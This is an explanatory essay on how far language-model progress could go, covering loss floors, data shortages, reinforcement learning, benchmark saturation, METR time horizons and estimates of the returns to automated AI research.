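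Some models may already be close to the floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, for passages of 512 bytes. Kimi-K2-Base, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI, reached 0.638. If the estimate is right, that model's loss could fall by only about 7%. Yet between July 2025 and September 2026, the best score on one set of research-level mathematics problems rose from about 5% to nearly 98%. The companies behind the best models don't publish comparable losses, but a 7% improvement in predicting short passages seems unlikely to account for such a change.

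Loss is still a good guide to ability when little else changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mixture of text have similar abilities at the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. But the relationship varies widely from task to task, and models with lower loss sometimes perform worse. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) speculates that most abilities improve steadily as loss falls, but warns that loss might not correspond to general capability or intelligence.

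### How uncertain the floor is

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), at the research institute Epoch AI, tried to reproduce the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 data points from a published chart, using the position and colour of each dot. Their best fit was

$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The estimated floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original team confirmed that the main cause was a mistake in its settings, which had made the fitting program stop too early. The correction reduces the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor from about 0.25 to 0.16, which removes more than a third of the apparent room for improvement.

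Other text has a different floor. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a fit to C4, a large collection of web pages, implies a floor of about 1.87. The choice of equation matters even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gives a substantial floor, while the Farseer formula gives one close to zero. The paper defends a floor near zero on the grounds that a long enough passage occurs only once in a finite dataset, so only one continuation is possible. This is true of existing text, but a model that had memorised every continuation in its dataset would still be uncertain about code that nobody has written yet.

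In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much this kind of ambiguity affects forecasts. For each of four published sets of training runs, they looked for the highest and lowest curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, then extended those curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. At that scale, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

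Part of the disagreement came from the standard fitting method, which had missed the best fit by between 2% and 180%. But better fitting wouldn't remove the problem. On artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of about 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones grows. Estimating the irreducible loss requires extending the curve to infinity, so the estimate must be even less certain than these predictions.

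### The shortage of text

Training compute has grown much faster than the stock of human writing. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained once on all of it would have 15 trillion parameters and need $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP to train.

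Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. According to earlier research described in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), repeating text for up to four passes is almost as good as using new text, but the benefit of further passes quickly diminishes. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that with many more passes, the model starts to memorise the training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Developers can delay this by discouraging extreme parameter values or averaging the predictions of several models.

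Another option is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in words hidden throughout a passage. Repeating the training text harms these models much less, but they also need more text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data as Chinchilla's law does for the same compute.

By the original Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model trained on a single pass through 300 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.73, only 0.04 above the floor. This suggests that running out of text at that point would prevent little further improvement in prediction. But the calculation assumes 600 times as much text as the largest amount in DeepMind's experiments, and Mlodozeniec and Frei found this kind of extrapolation unreliable.

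Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the data shortage relatively smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. Generated data can teach a model something new if there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time studying how performance grows with this kind of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

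$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R$ is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, $R_0$ is its starting value, and $A$ is its ceiling. $C$ is the compute used, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which $R$ is halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. If $R_0$ is 0.2, $A$ is 0.6 and $B$ is 1, the success rate is 24% at a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 56% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

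The team fitted the formula to the first 50,000 hours of a run that used its own method on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the formula closely predicted the next 50,000. But the ceiling changed with the method. Training used one program to generate answers and another to adjust the model, and small rounding differences made them compute different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger models also had higher ceilings, and some methods that led early on had lower ceilings than others. $A$ is therefore a practical ceiling for one method and one model.

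Most training runs end too early to estimate even this ceiling. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), most runs covered only the early part of the curve, and the data were sufficient to fit the whole curve for only one model size, 20 million parameters. But the loss before reinforcement learning strongly predicted performance after it, with correlations of -0.93 to -0.99, so text prediction remains relevant even when other training produces much of the improvement.

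Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. One test is to give the model many attempts at each problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a problem it never solves is probably well beyond it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this test, training often raised the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024, especially in mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training one model on mathematics raised the single-attempt rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 from 34% to 51%.

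They also compared the model's strategies before and after training. After training, it used fewer strategies per problem, but 12.7% of its answers used one that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. That doesn't prove these strategies were new. If the original model used a strategy 2% of the time, 16 attempts would miss it 72% of the time. The results are consistent with a ceiling set mostly by earlier training, but they don't show that reinforcement learning can never raise it.

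Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for its predecessor GPT-4o. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write long chains of reasoning, and the model's accuracy rose with the compute used in training and in answering. An estimate of the ceiling of LLMs based only on the Chinchilla formula would have missed both sources of improvement.

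### Why early growth doesn't reveal the limit

Far below its limit, an S-shaped curve looks exponential whatever the limit is. Take two curves that both start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of 0.7 a year, so they roughly double each year. One has a limit of 1,000 and the other a limit of a million:

| Years | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 33 |
| 8 | 213 | 270 |
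| 10 | 523 | 1,095 |
| 12 | 817 | 4,427 |

After five years, the curves differ by only 3%, although one limit is a thousand times the other. After eight years, the lower curve's growth rate has fallen from 0.7 to about 0.55. A forecaster might notice this slowdown, but one delayed product launch could have the same effect on a real trend. The limit becomes easy to see only when the curve has risen much of the way to it.

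Real data can be ambiguous even about whether progress is speeding up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company's index of model performance had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate included models Anthropic hadn't released. But thezvi, a commentator on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, you could argue there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace.

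Because the curve gives so little warning of a slowdown, it makes sense to look for possible causes. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to become S-shaped eventually but say nobody knows when the slowdown will start.

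### Tests with a maximum score

Scores on any percentage-based benchmark will plateau if systems get good enough. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from a best score of about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to saturation 14 months later. Epoch AI had mathematicians write the 50 original problems, which were research-level and had definite answers that a computer could check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

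Epoch's June 2026 update corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers. A perfect mathematician can't score 100% on a test if its answer key is wrong, so the highest possible score on the original version was unknown.

Open problems avoid one of these limits. The writer of an ordinary test question has to know the answer, so the test can't be harder than what people can already solve. FrontierMath Erdős uses Paul Erdős's open problems, which have no answer key, so judges have to check the argument itself, by reading it or by using a program such as Lean. Solving one of these problems can show that a system has gone beyond what mathematicians know, and mathematicians can keep adding new problems.

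The maximum score on a set of open problems is unknown, because some may be impossible to settle from the usual axioms. Others may need decades of new theory. If the score stops rising, that could mean either that the remaining problems are much harder or that the systems have stopped improving. Judges also have to check whether a solution already exists in a forgotten paper, as the solutions GPT-5 found in 2025 did.

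ARC-AGI-3 has a different problem, because its scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In this test, a system must work out the rules and goals of simple video games by playing them without instructions. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model what is on the screen, keeps a record of earlier moves and carries out the action the model chooses. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model has in view.

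The standard score is better for comparing models, and the higher score is closer to what the model can do at its best. A forecaster who saw only the standard score would have concluded that Astra was 37 points from the maximum, but better software was enough to close the gap. Neither score shows how Astra would do on harder games, and the foundation doesn't claim that the result makes Astra AGI.

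### Scales without a maximum

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure ability without a fixed top score. METR has people complete a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve for the probability of success:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $b$ is the steepness of the curve and $h$ is the time horizon, the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. If $h$ is 16 hours and $b$ is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person four hours and 20% of those that take a person 64 hours. The system may finish much faster than a person.

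METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set had too few long tasks. The scale has no maximum, but any particular set of tasks can measure horizons only up to a limit.

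METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. The models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

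Even a straight line on METR's chart may not represent steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

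The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical model gives each AI system an ability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and assumes that the expected score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates systems. Suppose $D$ is 140 and $a$ is 0.2. Raising ability from 130 to 150 increases the score from 12% to 88%, but raising it from 150 to 170 adds only another 12 points. The index can still register the second improvement if some harder benchmark separates the systems. Epoch links easy and hard benchmarks through the systems that have taken both.

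According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. As a rule of thumb, five points correspond to a doubling of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, so this rate implies a doubling about every four months. The scale has no natural zero or maximum, so a forecaster can't work out from a score of 167 what fraction of the possible improvement is complete. But if the index levelled off while it still included hard, unsaturated benchmarks, that would be much better evidence of a real plateau than a high score on any one of them.

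### Past forecasts of a plateau

People have often predicted that LLMs were about to reach their limit. In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an article called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. Marcus had mainly criticised the reliability of deep learning, and models still make mistakes, but progress continued over the next few years, contrary to his title.

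Carlini recalls thinking, around 2021, that a system trained to predict the next token wouldn't be able to stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, which soon proved wrong. He also recalls people saying in 2024 that models wouldn't get much better than GPT-4, shortly before reasoning models surpassed it by a wide margin. GPT-4.5 then seemed to him only slightly better than GPT-4. Around the same time, the forum essay *A Bear Case* predicted steeply diminishing returns, but the best score on Epoch's index has continued to climb. The essay may have been right that simply making models larger was bringing smaller gains, but developers found other ways to improve them.

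Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, blames some of these failures on extrapolating from what AI could do at the time. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in an influential economics paper that computers could do only what programmers could specify in advance. By the late 2010s, economists were describing AI as a cheap way to make predictions. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

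Erdil prefers to estimate a task's difficulty from the resources the human brain needs for it. In his example calculation, developers already have as much computing power as a brain, so he assumes they still need a good enough learning algorithm. He estimates that finding one would take at most $10^{45}$ FLOP, an upper limit on the useful computation in all of evolution, and that developers have used up to $10^{30}$ so far. If each power of ten in between is equally likely to be enough, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the 15 powers and has a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the real chance should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed range. If the upper limit were $10^{35}$, the same method would give 60% before any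 adjustment.

Forecasts of rapid progress have failed too. Carlini quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in the 1970s that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Researchers then put their hopes in expert systems, which used rules written by people, and progress with these systems did plateau. Past forecasts that LLMs would plateau have been wrong, but that doesn't show that the next one will be.

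Carlini uses the American space programme as an example of a plateau that could not be foreseen from the technical trend. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in its first three years and another fourfold in the next four, and NASA put people on the moon in 1969. The rapid progress ended because that share halved within a few years, a cause that an engineer studying only rockets would have missed.

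### The case against current methods

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, Alliancy, 2026). He argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and taken in roughly two megabytes a second through the eyes, or about $10^{14}$ bytes. That is about as much data as all the text used to train the largest LLMs, and much of what the child sees is never written down. He wants machines to learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data, and to plan by predicting the results of their actions.

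LeCun also thinks that mistakes build up as an LLM writes one token after another. How much this matters depends on whether the system can notice and correct its errors. His argument about text is harder to dismiss, because much practical skill never appears in writing. But he has previously underestimated what text contains. In a January 2022 interview, he said that no LLM, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, models were correctly answering that the object would move.

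That mistake doesn't settle whether an LLM could run a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. LeCun believes that machines will eventually surpass people, so his objection is about how far one method can go in practice. The objection is also becoming harder to test, because developers now train LLMs on images, give them tools and use reinforcement learning. If such a system reached human level after learning from large amounts of video, both LeCun and his opponents could claim they were right. Carlini advises sceptics to name in advance a specific thing they think LLMs will never do, and to change their minds if LLMs do it.

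Other critics accept that benchmark scores are rising but doubt that the scores reflect performance on real work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes this case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their staff gave to AI systems. The systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. The length of the OpenAI tasks also grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates would predict.

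Some of the gap arises because METR times its tasks against generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Accounting for that would still leave a gap of three or four times. Real tasks are also messier than benchmark tasks, and often have no automatic check for success. Naam's data are good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do unaided in a company, but weaker evidence about the upper limit of machine intelligence, because they cover only a few months and two companies.

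METR's results on judgement point to a possible reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer quickly, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm. If skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to other tasks, LLMs could become superhuman at the checkable ones while improving slowly at the rest. METR has only just started measuring the harder-to-check tasks, so there is no long trend to extrapolate.

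### The range of expert forecasts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a wide range of outcomes as plausible by 2030. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because of data or energy shortages. It could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research.

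The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels in April and May 2026 when they expected AGI, and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although multiplying panel medians isn't always exact.

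These dates are later than many in the AI industry expect, partly because the definition is demanding. A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI lags could delay the date by years. The institute has also said recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panels answered before GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 and before METR found that models could not yet design a useful test.

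## How far AI systems that do AI research could go

AI could reach and pass human level much sooner than those panels expect if AI systems took over AI research. The British statistician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

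Good argued that self-improving machines would make progress faster than people could, and that they would reach levels people could never have reached. Suppose the best possible AI is 1,000 times as good as today's, which is about ten doublings away. Human researchers who manage one doubling a year would need ten years to reach that limit. If machines do the work, and the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they would need just under two years. They would reach the same limit about eight years sooner. Good's second claim is true only if people would have run out of researchers, money or patience before reaching that limit.

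People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that contributes to its own development to one that fully automates it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of researchers and chips stops growing. It shows that Good's claim that ultraintelligent machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion is too strong, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

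### The returns to software research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all AI research but the number of chips stayed fixed. Only software, which they define to include training methods, data and the tools around a model, could then improve. They argue that developers could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would immediately become much faster. Whether it then kept accelerating would depend on the returns to research, $r$, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. One doubling of software can be pictured as the same chips running twice as many copies of the AI.

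If $r$ is 2, the next doubling of software takes $2^{1/2}$, or 1.41, times as much research as the last one. But the last doubling also doubled the number of automated researchers, so the work takes only 0.71 times as long. If $r$ is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research, and twice as many researchers need twice as long to do it. The table shows how many months each doubling would take if the first took six:

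| Doubling | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Third | 24 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 48 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Fifth | 96 | 6 | 1.5 |

Eth and Davidson think software efficiency has recently doubled roughly every six months, a figure they chose from between two estimates. One estimate, of training efficiency, gave eight months but left out improvements made after the main training run. The other, an informal estimate of the cost of running LLMs, gave 3.6 months but included cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

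Ajeya Cotra calls the accelerating case "foom" and the slowing one "fizzle", according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. The boundary is at $r = 1$, and most published estimates are close to it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several of them with a new one:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of $r$ | Range |
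|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields (Eth and Davidson) | none given | 1–4 |
| Efficiency at fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Eth and Davidson conclude that $r$ is probably above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the estimate for language models, are more cautious. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they blame the disagreement between experts on flawed data and models. For example, the number of researchers and the supply of chips for experiments grew at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the past what would happen if only the number of researchers grew.

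### Why the returns must fall near a limit

With $r$ at 2, the doublings in the table would get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 20 months. This can't happen if software quality has a limit. Software at half that limit can double only once more, however many times the amount of research doubles. So $r$ must approach zero as software nears the limit.

One simple formula with this property is $r = r_0(1 - S/K)$, where $S$ is the quality of the software, $K$ is its limit and $r_0$ is the value of $r$ far below the limit. If $r_0$ is 2, then $r$ is 1.8 at a tenth of the limit, 1 at half of it and 0.2 at nine tenths. Progress would keep accelerating until the software was one doubling from its limit, so an accelerating trend would give almost no warning that the limit was near.

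Returns could also fall much earlier, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that developers can make only once: removing duplicated text from the training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* calls this effect "frontier hardening". It also considers the delay before an improvement speeds up research, since developers must first test the idea, train a new model with it and put that model to work. If this takes two months, there can be at most six rounds a year. Eth and Davidson agree that long training runs and limited compute for experiments would slow an intelligence explosion, but point out that better algorithms also make training and experiments faster.

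One part of a system can reach its limit long before the rest. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency and so can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, if training needs two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, even eliminating that process's compute use would only halve the total. The result would be a temporary "growth spurt", so a value of $r$ above 1 this year doesn't guarantee that acceleration will continue.

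### Forethought's estimate of the distance to the limits

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is an attempt to put numbers on how far an explosion could go. Forethought, a research organisation, measured the distance in effective compute:

| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software | about $10^{12}$ times |
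| Chip technology | about $10^{6}$ times |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | about $10^{5}$ times |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | about $10^{14}$ times |

The software estimate starts by comparing a model with the human brain. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ FLOP, and that training a future GPT-6 would take $10^{29}$. If an operation in the model were as useful as one in the brain, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient at learning. The brain isn't the best possible learner either, because people spend little of their lives on focused study, much of what they learn from is of poor quality, and their brains have to meet biological constraints. Forethought uses an estimate that removing these disadvantages would improve efficiency by a further factor of $10^4$ to $10^{10}$. The combined improvement is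 between $10^9$ and $10^{15}$, with a midpoint of $10^{12}$.

For chips, the calculation uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At about ten erasures per 8-bit operation, the limit would allow $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per joule, compared with about $10^{13}$ in 2025. Conventional chip designs would stop improving much sooner, after a gain of about 200 times.

Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that production could grow until they use 100 times that share. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, so the energy available to AI chips could grow by a combined factor of about 300,000.

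Adding better chips to the software gains would bring the total to about $10^{18}$, and producing more chips on Earth would bring it to about $10^{23}$. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions. The software figure is especially uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000, which alone would put the gap between the brain and GPT-6 anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million. The further factor for better data and algorithms is a judgement, and no theorem sets a minimum amount of compute for learning what a person knows.

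Effective compute also isn't the same as capability. Cunningham and colleagues use a fit in which the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If this held over twelve such increases, software alone would add about 180 points, more than four times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has data near that range or knows what a system with such a score could do.

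If Forethought's estimate is roughly right, it supports Good's claim about how far AI could go. A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings. It would take about a trillion times as much research as people have done so far if $r$ is 1, and a million times as much even if $r$ is 2. Human researchers would probably stop far below the limit, but the number of automated researchers would grow as the software improved.

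In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project assumed that AI progress would become about 5 times faster with a superhuman programmer, 250 times faster with a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 times faster with a general superintelligence. If software efficiency now triples each year, Forethought's trillionfold improvement amounts to only 25 years of progress at the present pace. At 250 times that pace, developers would use it up in about five weeks. Speedups this large could therefore last only briefly unless the limit is much higher than Forethought thinks. Superintelligence might still arrive within those weeks, because nobody knows how much improvement it requires.

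### When people still do part of the research

Eth and Davidson's explosion begins once AI can do every research task. Tadepalli asks whether one could begin while people still have to do some of them. The people who remain limit how much research gets done, even if AI does everything else instantly. With unlimited compute, the maximum research capacity is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{L}{(1-a)^{1/(1-s)}}$$

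where $L$ is the amount of human labour, $a$ is the share of tasks that AI can do, and $s$ measures how well more work on one task can make up for less work on another. The table gives the maximum as a multiple of $L$:

| Share automated | $s = 0$ | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 0.61$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

When AI can do 90% of the tasks, everyone can move to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all ($s = 0$), this is the only gain. If $s$ is 0.5, the unlimited supply of automated work adds another factor of ten. For example, a team that can run any number of experiments doesn't need to choose them as carefully. Tadepalli uses 0.61 as the main estimate, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

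This human-bottleneck bound limits the amount of research, not the intelligence of the systems it produces. It also disappears if AI can do every task. Until then, a shortage of AI labour may limit research more. If a company has 1,000 researchers and its chips can run AI equivalent to 9,000 more, its research capacity can't exceed that of 10,000 people. With 99% of tasks automated and $s$ at 0.5, the human-bottleneck bound would be 10 million people, but the company would have far too few chips to reach it.

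An explosion in Tadepalli's model therefore requires AI to learn the remaining tasks fast enough and to become cheaper to run fast enough. Each requirement has its own version of $r$, and both must be above 1.

For the first estimate, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its METR time horizon, and that the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those of METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the work that people still do. Excluding the part of the trend due to increased compute, the returns come to 3.45. The second estimate uses the yearly growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold, and in research staff, about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

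Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only the spread of the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Estimates of efficiency also vary the most across sources, from about 9% to more than threefold improvement a year.

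The figure of 3.45 may be too high. METR's tasks mostly have answers that are easy to check, while some short research tasks, such as deciding which result to pursue, depend on judgement. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments. Other simplifications may make an explosion look less likely than it is. In the model, AI never takes over the last human tasks, and better-than-human research judgement counts only as an increase in efficiency.

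### Evidence on the strength of the feedback

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues reported that research was becoming harder in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence that progress doesn't continue by itself, but it doesn't show that $r$ is below 1. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, which implies an $r$ of nearly 5. The chip industry had to keep hiring because better chips didn't automatically increase the number of designers, whereas AI that improved its own software would increase its own workforce.

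Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong this feedback is in AI. They multiplied the return to research, which they put at about 1, by 6.5, the number of points the Epoch index gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if this product, multiplied by the proportional rise in research effort from one extra index point, exceeds 1. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

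The available data suggest a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If the real gain was twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, it was 4% per point.

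The comparison with 15% is uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while another estimate the paper cites is tenfold. If only that figure changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would then be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. The paper reports that the feedback appears to be getting stronger and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

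Much of the evidence for strong feedback comes from companies reporting on themselves:

- Anthropic reported that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Extra lines of code don't necessarily mean better research.
- Anthropic also compared research decisions by Claude with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025.
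- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The figure measures use of AI, not what the company gained from it.

Anthropic has also divided its model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one. By its count, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company made the ratings with its own models and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check them. If 26% were the automated share in Tadepalli's formula and $s$ were 0.5, even unlimited compute wouldn't double research capacity. A fourfold increase would need an automated share of 50%. The comparison is rough, because AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, but it is another reason to doubt the fourfold figure.

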